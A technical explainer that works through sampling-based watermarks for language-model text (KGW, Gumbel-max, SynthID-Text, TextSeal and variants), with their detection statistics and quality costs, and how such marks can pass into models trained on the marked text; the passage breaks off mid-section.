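# Sampling watermarks for generated text, and whether models trained on that text inherit them

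## How a language model picks words and what a statistical watermark adds

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a language model's choice of words. The model's operator uses a secret number, called the key, to influence the random part of that choice, and can later use the same key to test whether a text came from the model. The pattern adds no characters to the text, and a reader without the key cannot see it.

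Researchers developed such watermarks to tell machine-written text from human writing. They later found that when a developer trains a second model on watermarked text, a weak form of the pattern may pass into that model. Researchers call such text "radioactive", and this property may let the owner of the first model show that somebody used its output as training data.

### From scores to words

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

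Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The probability of "all" is then

e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^−0.5) = 3.32 / 7.49 = 0.44

and the other three come out at 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program that runs the model still has to pick one word. Most systems sample, because always taking the likeliest word makes the text bland and repetitive and gives the same answer every time a prompt is repeated. To sample, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 means "all", from 0.44 to 0.77 means "the", from 0.77 to 0.92 means "your", and anything higher means "that". If the number is 0.61, the program adds "the" to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token.

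Operators can adjust how random the sampling is with a setting called temperature. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 widens the differences between logits and one above 1 narrows them.

| Next word | Logit | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
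| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

### Replacing the dice with a key

The number 0.61 in this procedure only has to look random. A keyed hash function can supply such a number. It takes the secret key and some input and returns a value that seems arbitrary to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same key and input. Cryptographers call the ideal version a pseudorandom function, which no efficient program can tell apart from a truly random function. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game whose players read their moves off the digits of pi, starting somewhere far along, instead of rolling a die. The game plays out just as it would have with dice, but anyone who knows pi can look at the record of moves afterwards and work out where they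 came from.

For text, the input to the hash is usually the last few tokens, called the window. With a window of two tokens (k = 2), the example's input is "thanks for". Hashing this input combined with the key gives a seed, which fixes the pseudorandom numbers for that step. A key holder who later finds "thanks for the" in an essay can hash the same two words with the key and recover the same seed.

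To check that a draw of 0.61 should have produced "the", the examiner would need the model's probabilities at that point, which depend on a prompt the examiner normally doesn't have. Practical schemes avoid this problem by using the seed to give every token in the vocabulary its own pseudorandom score, then favouring tokens with high scores. The examiner can recompute the scores from the text and the key, without the prompt or the model.

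*My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the simplest case, in which several tokens are equally probable. The program picks the one with the highest score. The choice looks uniformly random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can add up the scores across the text and find the total suspiciously high. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, text written without the key will average about 0.5 per token. Picking the higher-scoring of two tokens raises the average to two thirds, and picking the highest of four raises it to four fifths. One token isn't enough to detect the watermark, but the excess adds up, and in a prototype that the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built at OpenAI, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

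Each score depends only on a short run of tokens, so deleting a word or swapping two sentences removes evidence only near the edit. But Aaronson conceded that a full paraphrase by another model would defeat the scheme.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides each scheme of this type into a seed generator, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function. The schemes differ mainly in the sampling algorithm, for which the field has two starting points. One is Aaronson's proposal, made while he was on leave at OpenAI, which replaces the random draw and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Aaronson later recounted in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed it, partly for fear that customers would dislike the idea and go elsewhere, though Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have since adopted related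 schemes. The other is KGW, introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which biases the draw by using the seed to select a "green list" of tokens and raising their logits before the softmax step.

Both had a precursor at Google, designed to protect training data. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) worried that machine translations on the web were entering the data for the next generation of translation systems. About half of the Tagalog–English material they had collected from the web came from pages that used automatic translation modules. They therefore generated 100 candidate translations of each sentence, hashed each candidate into a string of ones and zeros, and favoured candidates with more ones. Google could then recognise its own translations and discard them.

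### Where only one word will do

A watermark can work only where the model has a choice of tokens. Entropy measures how much choice there is. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token is certain. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is each token's probability. The four-word example has an entropy of about 1.75 bits at temperature 1, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four equally likely words. At temperature 0.1, it falls to about 0.3 bits.

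A guessing game shows roughly where entropy is high in ordinary prose. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a hidden text one letter at a time and corrected them when they were wrong. In the example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the wrong guesses cluster at the beginnings of words and at places where many different words could follow, which are the places with room for a watermark.

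Elsewhere the model has very little choice. After "Barack", it will almost always continue with "Obama". After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct continuation is "Mathematica". Forcing a different token would make the text wrong, and the obvious token is no evidence of a watermark, since a human would have written it too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give another example from code, a standard loop that sums an array, where the first few tokens largely determine the rest. So code and short factual answers carry weaker marks than essays do, and a long text can be nearly unmarked if it consists mostly of quotation.

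The entropy available to a watermark depends on the model as well as the subject. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves less entropy, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further.

### What a test result means

Every test discussed here starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the examiner tries to rule out. When testing a text, the null hypothesis is that whoever wrote it did not know the key. The examiner computes the text's score and then the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis is true.

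In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, their model wrote 36 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list at each step. Chance alone would make about 9 of those tokens green, but 28 were, which gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A text's p-value is the probability that an unwatermarked text would score at least as high. It is easy to misread as the probability that the text itself is unwatermarked. Someone who checks a million human-written essays and flags every p-value below 0.01 should expect to wrongly accuse about ten thousand people.

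The examiner sets a threshold and classifies any text that scores above it as watermarked. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that score above the threshold, and the true-positive rate is the share of marked texts that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. In another experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated texts of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, and set the threshold at about 128 green tokens. In theory, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed that threshold. In the experiment, 98.4% of the watermarked texts exceeded it. Those that didn't were mostly low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model had reproduced human writing from its training data almost word for word.

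A true-positive rate means little on its own because it rises and falls with the false-positive rate. Dathathri and colleagues compare watermarks by their true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%.

### Alice, Bob and radioactive text

A language model gets its probabilities from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. The error at each step, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "So long and thanks for the" and the model gave the last word a probability of 0.33, the loss at that word is −log 0.33. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that "the" becomes slightly more probable in that position. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised collection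 of text, often instructions paired with good answers.

Paying people to write good answers is expensive, so developers often have an existing model write them. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) to pass on the teacher's abilities. Developers can also train on another model's outputs by accident, for example when crowdworkers hired to write answers secretly use ChatGPT.

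Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two characters in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Alice owns a chat model and watermarks all its output. Bob fine-tunes his own model on a dataset that may include some of that output. Alice suspects that it does and wants to find out.

Alice's options depend partly on her access to Bob's model and on her own records. If Bob has published the weights, Alice can run any text through the model and read its predictions at every position. If he offers the model only through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns text, she sees only the returned text. The test is "supervised" if Alice has kept everything her model wrote for Bob's account, and "unsupervised" if Bob used accounts that she cannot link to him. Sander and colleagues regard the unsupervised case as the most realistic.

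Without a watermark, Alice might try membership inference, a family of methods that estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data, often from how low the model's loss on that text is. But she would need to have stored the text, and Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) object in *Radioactive data* that these methods don't give a level of statistical significance for their results.

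With a watermark, Alice can test whether her model wrote a given text, or whether Bob trained his model on text that hers wrote. The authorship test takes a text as its input, while the training test takes a model and has the null hypothesis that Bob did not train on Alice's watermarked output. Sander and colleagues found that running the authorship test on some of Bob's output is an ineffective way to detect training. The green lists for different windows are unrelated, so Bob's model can show a trace of the watermark only after windows that occurred in the watermarked text he trained on, and ordinary output contains too few of those windows for the trace to stand out.

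Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the term "radioactive" in work on images, by analogy with medical tracers. They imperceptibly altered the pixels of training pictures to shift a neural network's internal representation of each picture in a random direction, using a different direction for each category of picture. When a classifier was trained on the altered pictures, its weights shifted toward those directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given vector, so such alignment is unlikely to arise by chance. On ImageNet, a test for this alignment gave p-values below 10⁻⁴ even when only 1% of the training pictures were marked, and the classifier's accuracy changed by no more than about 0.1%.

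Sablayrolles and colleagues had to design an image watermark that would survive training. They argue that an ordinary one would not have worked, because a classifier learns to ignore any detail that doesn't help it sort the pictures. A text watermark can survive training more easily because it is in the choice of the next token, which is what a language model trains to predict.

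## How a green-list scheme shifts the next-token distribution

KGW changes the model's probabilities before the program samples from them. Two settings control the change. Gamma is the green list's share of the vocabulary, usually a quarter or a half, and delta is the amount the program adds to the logit of each green token.

### One step of generation

To produce one token, the program goes through five steps:

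1. It runs the model on the text so far and gets a logit for every token.
2. It hashes the window with the key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
3. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, with a share gamma of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds delta to every green logit and leaves the red ones alone.
5. It applies softmax, so that the probabilities again sum to 1, and samples.

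In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", if "your" is the only green word and delta is 3, its probability rises from 0.15 to 0.78, while "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.12, "the" from 0.33 to 0.09 and "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. The red words keep the same relative probabilities, so "all" is still about a third more likely than "the". At the next step, the window moves forward one token and the program makes a new split, in which "your" may well be red.

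The "soft" version of the scheme adds delta to the logit of every green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a "hard" version, which never samples a red token, as if delta were infinite. With half the vocabulary green, about half the tokens chosen by a writer who doesn't know the lists would be red, and the chance of writing 16 tokens without a red one is 1 in 65,536. The hard version therefore gives a very strong watermark, but it fails when only one word fits and that word is red. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the program has to write something else. In the soft version, the logit of "Obama" is usually so far above the others that it remains the highest even after delta is added to the green tokens.

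The third step is slow if the program shuffles a vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens each time. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) replace the shuffle with a pseudorandom coin flip for each token, which makes the token green with probability gamma. The size of the green list then varies a little from one generated token to the next, but they prove that the detection statistics stay the same. Their version added less than 1% to the generation time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

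### How far the green probability rises

Let g be the green mass, meaning the total probability of all the green tokens before the shift. Let Z be the sum of exponentials that softmax divides by. The green tokens contribute g·Z to that sum and the red tokens (1 − g)·Z. Adding delta to a logit multiplies its exponential by e^delta, so the green part becomes g·Z·e^delta and the red part doesn't change. Z cancels, which leaves

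green probability after the shift = g·e^delta / (g·e^delta + 1 − g)

The shift multiplies the odds of a green token by e^delta, which is about 20 when delta is 3. Gamma doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because g equals gamma on average over random green lists, though g can be far from gamma at any one step.

With gamma = 0.25, a model that spreads its probability over many tokens puts about a quarter of it on green ones, so g is close to 0.25. With delta = 3, the formula gives 5.02 / (5.02 + 0.75), so the chance of picking a green token rises from about 0.25 to about 0.87.

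Now suppose a single red token has a probability of 0.99. In the worst case, the remaining 0.01 is all green. The green probability rises from 0.01 to 0.17, and the red token falls only to about 0.83. If a quarter of the remainder is green, which is the average case, the red token keeps about 0.94.

### A floor on the number of green tokens

Real text mixes open choices with forced ones. To predict how many green tokens a whole passage will contain, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define a measure called spike entropy. For a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and a constant z called the modulus, it is

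S = sum of pᵢ / (1 + z·pᵢ)

In the sum that defines spike entropy, a small probability contributes almost its full value, while the denominator reduces the contribution of a large one. Spike entropy is therefore close to 1 when the model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, and falls to its minimum of 1 / (1 + z) when one token is certain. The modulus z depends on the watermark's settings, gamma and delta: z = (1 − gamma)(e^delta − 1) / (1 + gamma(e^delta − 1)).

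If S is the average spike entropy over T tokens, then the expected number of green tokens is at least

T · S · gamma·e^delta / (1 + gamma(e^delta − 1))

The fraction at the end is the shift formula with g equal to gamma, and its value in the worked case was 0.87. The bound in that case is therefore close to 0.87·T when S is near 1. S is at its minimum when every token is certain, and the expression then reduces to gamma·T, the number of green tokens expected by chance.

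The average number of green tokens also has a ceiling. The shift formula has diminishing returns as g grows, so its average over many steps can't exceed its value at g = gamma. In the experiment with 200-token texts (gamma 0.5, delta 2), the average spike entropy was 0.807, which gives a floor of 142.2 green tokens. The ceiling was about 176, and the measured average was 159.5.

Some of the sample texts have spike entropy close to the minimum, which is 0.57 with these settings. One passage, in which the model reproduced a sports interview almost word for word, had a spike entropy of 0.58 and contained slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. An ice hockey report full of dates and scores had a spike entropy of 0.62 and fell short of the detection threshold. Two ordinary news passages, with spike entropies of 0.68 and 0.77, scored far above the threshold.

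*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the ceiling as its estimate of the green share, arguing that g stays near gamma when the vocabulary is large. The paper reports a close match in its tests. But g is far from gamma after "Barack", and in the 200-token experiment the estimate would have been 88%, compared with a measured 80%. An operator who used this estimate to choose gamma and delta could overestimate how detectable the watermark would be in predictable text.

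### How many tokens to hash

With a window of one token, the green list is the same after every "the". If "cat" is red after "the", the model will write "the cat" a little too rarely in all its output, which makes the output less varied. Anyone who collects enough output can also work out the list by counting which words follow "the". Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that recovering every list by brute force takes about V^(1+k) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and k is the window length. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens when k is 1 and 125 trillion when k is 2.

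Longer windows repeat less often but are more fragile. Changing one word changes the seeds of the next k tokens as well, so the examiner recovers the wrong green lists for all of them. If k is 5 and half the vocabulary is green, one edit can turn two or three of the following tokens red on top of the edited one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens for the plain scheme. (Window length also affects how easily a student model learns the watermark.)

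*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a way to use a wider window without making the watermark much more vulnerable to edits. To decide whether a candidate token is green, the program hashes it with just one of the k tokens before it, which a further hash selects. Editing a token then affects each of the next k positions with a probability of only 1/k, or about one position in total. The follow-up study *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that this design survived paraphrasing better than the alternatives at every window length. Under strong watermarking, however, both this design and the plain one-token window produced less varied text than designs that used a wider window and left the candidate out of the hash.

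Repetition can weaken detection as well as reduce variety, because a careful examiner counts each combination of window and token only once, and short windows produce more repeats. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had AI agents design watermarks. One of the agents' ideas was to start with a one-token window and lengthen it only when that window has already occurred, which keeps most windows short without producing repeats. The agents were working on schemes that leave the average distribution unchanged, but this way of choosing a window doesn't depend on that.

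Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, reduce the window to zero, so every step uses the same green list. They call this scheme Unigram and prove that it withstands twice as many edits as KGW with a one-token window, where changing a word can affect whether both that word and the next count as green. Unigram also survives shuffling, and a trick in which the user asks for an emoji after every word and then deletes them all. With a one-token window, the emoji would have seeded the green lists, so deleting them would remove the evidence of the watermark.

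Unigram's drawback is that it favours the same words everywhere, so an observer can start to guess the list from word frequencies alone. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the list easier to learn, but argue that an attacker without the original model would still find it surprisingly hard to exploit, and that the operator can replace the list from time to time.

### What the shift costs in quality

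In theory, the shift doesn't harm text quality at either extreme of entropy. If all tokens are equally good, it doesn't matter which ones the program favours, and if one token is certain, the shift can't displace it. The shift does harm at intermediate entropy, when the best few candidates are red and a mediocre one is green.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues bound how much the watermark can degrade the text. A green token's probability can grow by a factor of at most e^delta, and a red token's can't grow at all. Averaged over random green lists, each token's probability therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + gamma(e^delta − 1), and so does the expected loss under the original model. For gamma 0.25 and delta 3, this factor is 5.8, which is too loose to rule out a large drop in quality.

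*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* gives an estimate in place of a limit. It measures distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the tokens that the watermarked model writes. On the assumption that g is close to gamma, this comes to

delta·g′ − log(1 + gamma(e^delta − 1))

where g′ is the green probability after the shift. With gamma at 0.25, the distortion is 0.12 for a delta of 1, 0.47 for 2 and 0.86 for 3, and it can never exceed −log(0.25), or 1.39. Because it always rises with delta, an operator can decide how much distortion is acceptable and solve for delta.

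Measurements usually rely on perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss that a second, larger model assigns to the text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens. Ceppi and Sanchez generated text from 500 prompts with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, using a one-token window. The unwatermarked text had a perplexity of about 5.4. The table gives the increase under KGW and the AUROC, which is the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

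| Delta | Perplexity increase, gamma 0.25 | Perplexity increase, gamma 0.5 | AUROC, gamma 0.25 | AUROC, gamma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 6.91 | 4.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 6.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ceppi and Sanchez call the loss in text quality negligible up to a delta of 2, but perplexity had already risen by 18% to 25% at that setting. Raising delta beyond 5 made the text worse without making it any easier to detect.

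Low perplexity can be a sign of repetitive text, which is easy to predict. When Ceppi and Sanchez tested the design that hashes the candidate token, KGW's original hash function gave lower perplexity at high delta than their replacement did, but also much less varied text. At a delta of 10, its diversity score was 0.40, compared with 0.62 for the replacement and 0.70 for unmarked text.

Operators can recover some text quality with beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. With eight continuations, Kirchenbauer and colleagues strengthened the watermark with almost no rise in perplexity.

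### Code, and leaving predictable tokens alone

Code is the hardest case because it combines low entropy with no tolerance for error. Suppose a program contains fifteen near-certain tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, and all fifteen are red. Without a watermark, the model has an 86% chance of getting them all right. With gamma 0.25 and delta 3, each token's probability falls to about 0.94, and the chance of getting them all right falls to 43%.

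In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) give an example of a watermark breaking code. The model's first choice after "return" was "sum", which was correct but red, so the watermarked model wrote "mean" instead. Their remedy, SWEET, computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step and applies the shift only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector also skips low-entropy tokens when counting, so they don't dilute the share of green tokens.

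SWEET was tested on StarCoder, an open code model, with three sets of Python problems. The table gives the percentage of generated programs that passed their tests when each watermark was strong enough to be detected with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

| Problem set | No watermark | KGW | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4 | 25.3 | 32.6 |
| MBPP | 37.8 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| DS-1000 | 26.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

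The threshold needs tuning. Raising it always brings the code closer to its unmarked quality, but detection improves only up to a point and then declines as fewer tokens carry the mark. Detection is also more demanding than under KGW, because the examiner has to run a language model, ideally with the original prompt, to know which tokens to skip. Lee and colleagues found that a generic prompt or a smaller related model worked somewhat less well but still beat KGW. Renaming variables is a harder problem, because variable names make up much of the high-entropy part of a program. When Lee and colleagues renamed all the variables, AUROC fell to about 0.8.

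Later tests are less favourable. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite existing text with a watermark. On code, the pass rates of both KGW and SWEET fell faster than those of the other schemes as the watermark grew stronger, and no scheme combined a high pass rate with reliable detection. Aaronson's scheme did best, but even with it, the researchers detected essentially none of the working code from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The functions were short, averaging 80 to 180 tokens, but the larger model's output also had lower entropy than that of the smaller models. On passages from Dickens, skipping low-entropy tokens during detection brought only modest gains.

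Entropy thresholds can also cause errors in factual writing, because a model may be unsure of exactly the token that matters most, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving the Generation Quality of Watermarked Large Language Models*. A model that is unsure of a date has high entropy there, so SWEET would apply the shift and might push it towards the wrong year. On news summaries and long answers written by LLaMA-2-13B, they found that overlap with human reference texts fell as detection rose, but fell less when the green list was larger. They tried adding delta to any token that a separate scorer rated as important, even if it was red. This improved the text at a given detection rate but capped that rate, at 70.4% on the long answers when half the vocabulary was green.

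### Scaling the shift

*MorphMark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength of the shift according to the green mass instead of switching it on and off by entropy. At each step, the scheme moves a fraction r of the red probability to the green tokens, so the green mass rises from g to g + r(1 − g). If g is below a threshold, r is practically zero. Above the threshold, r grows with g, and in the simplest version it is a constant multiple of g. Wang, Gu and colleagues justify this with a score that adds the similarity between the old and new distributions to the gain in green probability. They prove that the r that maximizes this score always increases with g.

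KGW's constant delta also makes r rise with g, since rearranging the shift formula gives r = (e^delta − 1)g / (1 + (e^delta − 1)g). But r rises steeply even at low g. With delta at 3, KGW moves 16% of the red probability when g is only 0.01 and 49% when g is 0.05. MorphMark's threshold nearly eliminates the shift at low g, so the red token with a probability of 0.99 would keep almost exactly that probability. As in KGW, detection only requires counting green tokens, so it needs no language model.

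On OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022, KGW raised perplexity from 9.01 to 9.96 and the simplest version of MorphMark raised it to 9.74. After Wang and colleagues replaced 30% of the words with synonyms, they still detected 92.5% of the MorphMark texts and 81.5% of the KGW texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Fernandez and colleagues independently tested MorphMark on the Dickens passages, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary sampling. MorphMark gave a better balance of quality and detection than KGW and was about level with SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. Aaronson's scheme, which doesn't shift the probabilities, beat all three. When they switched to beam search, which can't be combined with Aaronson's scheme, KGW, MorphMark and SynthID all improved substantially.

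## Schemes that keep the average distribution unchanged

Unlike KGW, some schemes replace only the random draw. Each token then appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark, when averaged over all possible keys. Researchers call these schemes distortion-free, or non-distortionary. In practice, an operator chooses one key and keeps it, and a single key does change the choice of words.

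### Gumbel-max

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson described only the case of equally probable tokens. The full scheme by Aaronson and Kirchner, usually called Gumbel-max, handles unequal probabilities by raising each token's pseudorandom score, a number R between 0 and 1, to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for the token. The program then picks the token with the largest result.

The exponent reduces R more for less likely tokens, which makes them less likely to be chosen. An R of 0.9 becomes 0.81 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but 0.00003 for one with a probability of 0.01.

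Suppose that after "thanks for" the model allows three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the same step under three different keys.

| Token | p | Key A: R | Key A: R^(1/p) | Key B: R | Key B: R^(1/p) | Key C: R | Key C: R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
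| your | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The scheme picks "the" under key A, "all" under key B and "your" under key C. Under key B, "your" has the highest R but is not picked, because its probability is low.

Over many random keys, "all" wins exactly half the time, "the" 30% and "your" 20%. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a descendant of the scheme, gives the proof. The token with the largest R^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(R)/p. When R is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln(R)/p has an exponential distribution with rate p, like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, p times a minute on average. So the rule is equivalent to setting one alarm per token and choosing the token whose alarm rings first. The chance that a given alarm hasn't rung after t minutes is e^(−pt). Since the probabilities sum to 1, the chance that none has rung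 is e^(−t). The chance that a particular token's alarm rings first is its rate p multiplied by the integral of e^(−t) over all t from zero, which is 1, so the token is chosen with probability p.

(The name comes from an equivalent recipe, in which the program adds −ln(−ln R), a quantity with a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability and takes the maximum.)

The watermark is in the winning token's R, which averages 1/(1 + p), where p is that token's probability. In the example, the average is 0.67 when "all" wins, 0.77 when "the" wins and 0.83 when "your" wins. The overall average is 0.73, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.503, so tokens that are almost certain carry almost no signal here either.

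### Why the same prompt gets the same answer

Once the key and the window have fixed the R values, the choice of token is deterministic. If a user sends the same prompt twice, the first token is the same both times, so the next window is the same, and so on to the end of the answer. A user who dislikes an answer therefore can't get a different one by sending the prompt again.

The same mechanism can produce loops within one answer. When a window recurs, its R values recur too, so the program will probably pick the same token as before. If it does, the next window also repeats.

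Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, found that Gumbel-max text was more repetitive and of lower quality than text from other schemes, even when the program switched the watermark off at repeated windows. They instead used a green list with its bias removed. At each step, the key supplies a green list and a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the model's total probability for the green tokens, the program samples from those tokens in their original proportions. Otherwise it samples from the red ones in the same way. If the green total is 0.4, the program picks a green token 40% of the time over random keys, just as the model would have. The watermark can be detected because the number and the colour are linked. In this example, wherever a green token appears, the number was below 0.4, so it averages 0.2 instead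 of the 0.5 expected without the watermark. The choice within each list stays truly random, so the same prompt can still lead to different answers.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, the Gemini scheme that Anthropic later adopted for Claude, also keeps some real chance in the choice. Dathathri and colleagues select each token through a knockout tournament. With three rounds and the same three-token distribution, it might go like this:

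1. The program draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, repeats allowed. Suppose it draws "all" four times, "the" three times and "your" once.
2. The key and the window give each token a 0 or a 1 for every round, as if by coin flips. Say "all" gets 0, 1, 1, while "the" gets 1, 0, 1 and "your" gets 1, 0, 0.
3. In round one, the program pairs the candidates at random and keeps whichever has the higher first bit. "The" beats "all" and "your" beats "all". The other two pairs happen to be "all" against itself and "the" against itself, so the survivors are "the", "your", "all" and "the".
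4. In round two, "the" meets "your". Both have a 0, so a truly random coin flip decides, say for "your". "All" beats the other "the".
5. In round three, "all" beats "your" and becomes the next token.

Two of the winning token's three bits are ones, whereas a token chosen without the key would average one and a half. To test a text, the examiner recomputes these bits and checks whether ones are more common than they would be without the watermark.

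Dathathri and colleagues usually run 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates per token. The program can skip the draws and calculate their effect on the probabilities. Let r be the total probability of the tokens whose bit is 1 in the current round. Each token's probability then changes, by the formula in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), to

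new p = p · (1 + bit − r)

| Token | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.536 |
| the | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.338 | 0.413 |
| your | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.051 |

The formula also shows why the average distribution does not change. Over random keys, a token's bit and r both average one half, so the factor in brackets averages 1. Each round uses fresh bits, so this holds for any number of rounds. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) derives the same formula as the best compromise between favouring tokens with a 1 and staying close to the previous distribution.

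The result depends on having exactly two competitors in each match. With three, if only two tokens are possible and one has a probability of 0.9, that token would win a one-round tournament only 88.2% of the time on average. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a setting that strengthens the watermark but distorts the distribution.

More rounds give more evidence per token, with diminishing returns. Each round tends to concentrate the probability on fewer tokens, which leaves less entropy for the next. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects every scheme that stacks distortion-free layers. It proposes weakening each layer to leave more entropy for later ones. In its experiments, this made the overall watermark easier to detect and harder to remove.

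Before Google deployed the scheme, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up was 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and the share that were thumbs-down was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. They also asked raters to compare pairs of answers that a smaller model, Gemma 7B, gave to 3,000 questions, and found no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. These are good tests of whether a single answer gets worse, but they can't detect a loss of variety, because a person who rates one answer doesn't see the others that the model might have given.

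### TextSeal's two keys

Meta's TextSeal keeps Gumbel-max's rule and adds a second key. At each step, the program makes a truly random choice of key, taking the second with probability alpha, and then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p) under the chosen key. Each key gives every token its original probability on average, so the mixture does too.

With alpha at its default of 0.1, two answers to the same prompt use the same key at the first step 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and so begin with the same token. Answers that use different keys can still match by chance. In the three-token example, two answers share a first token 89% of the time, compared with 38% without a watermark and 100% under plain Gumbel-max. An even split between the keys lowers this to 69%, but a text must then be about twice as long to be detected with the same confidence. Still, even a modest chance of divergence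 at each step adds up, and once two answers diverge, their windows differ from then on.

Sander and colleagues also tried switching the watermark off at some steps. Skipping steps at the same rate regardless of entropy worked about as well as using the second key. They preferred two keys partly because they work with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The first key can mark the drafts and the second can mark the replacements.

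### One token, one text, many texts

Whether a scheme leaves the distribution unchanged depends on how much text one looks at. Dathathri and colleagues separate several levels of the claim. A sampling rule has single-token non-distortion if, averaged over random seeds, each token comes out with the probability the model gave it. A whole scheme has single-sequence non-distortion if, averaged over keys, every complete response has its original probability:

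average over keys of P(response | prompt, key) = P(response | prompt) under the unmarked model

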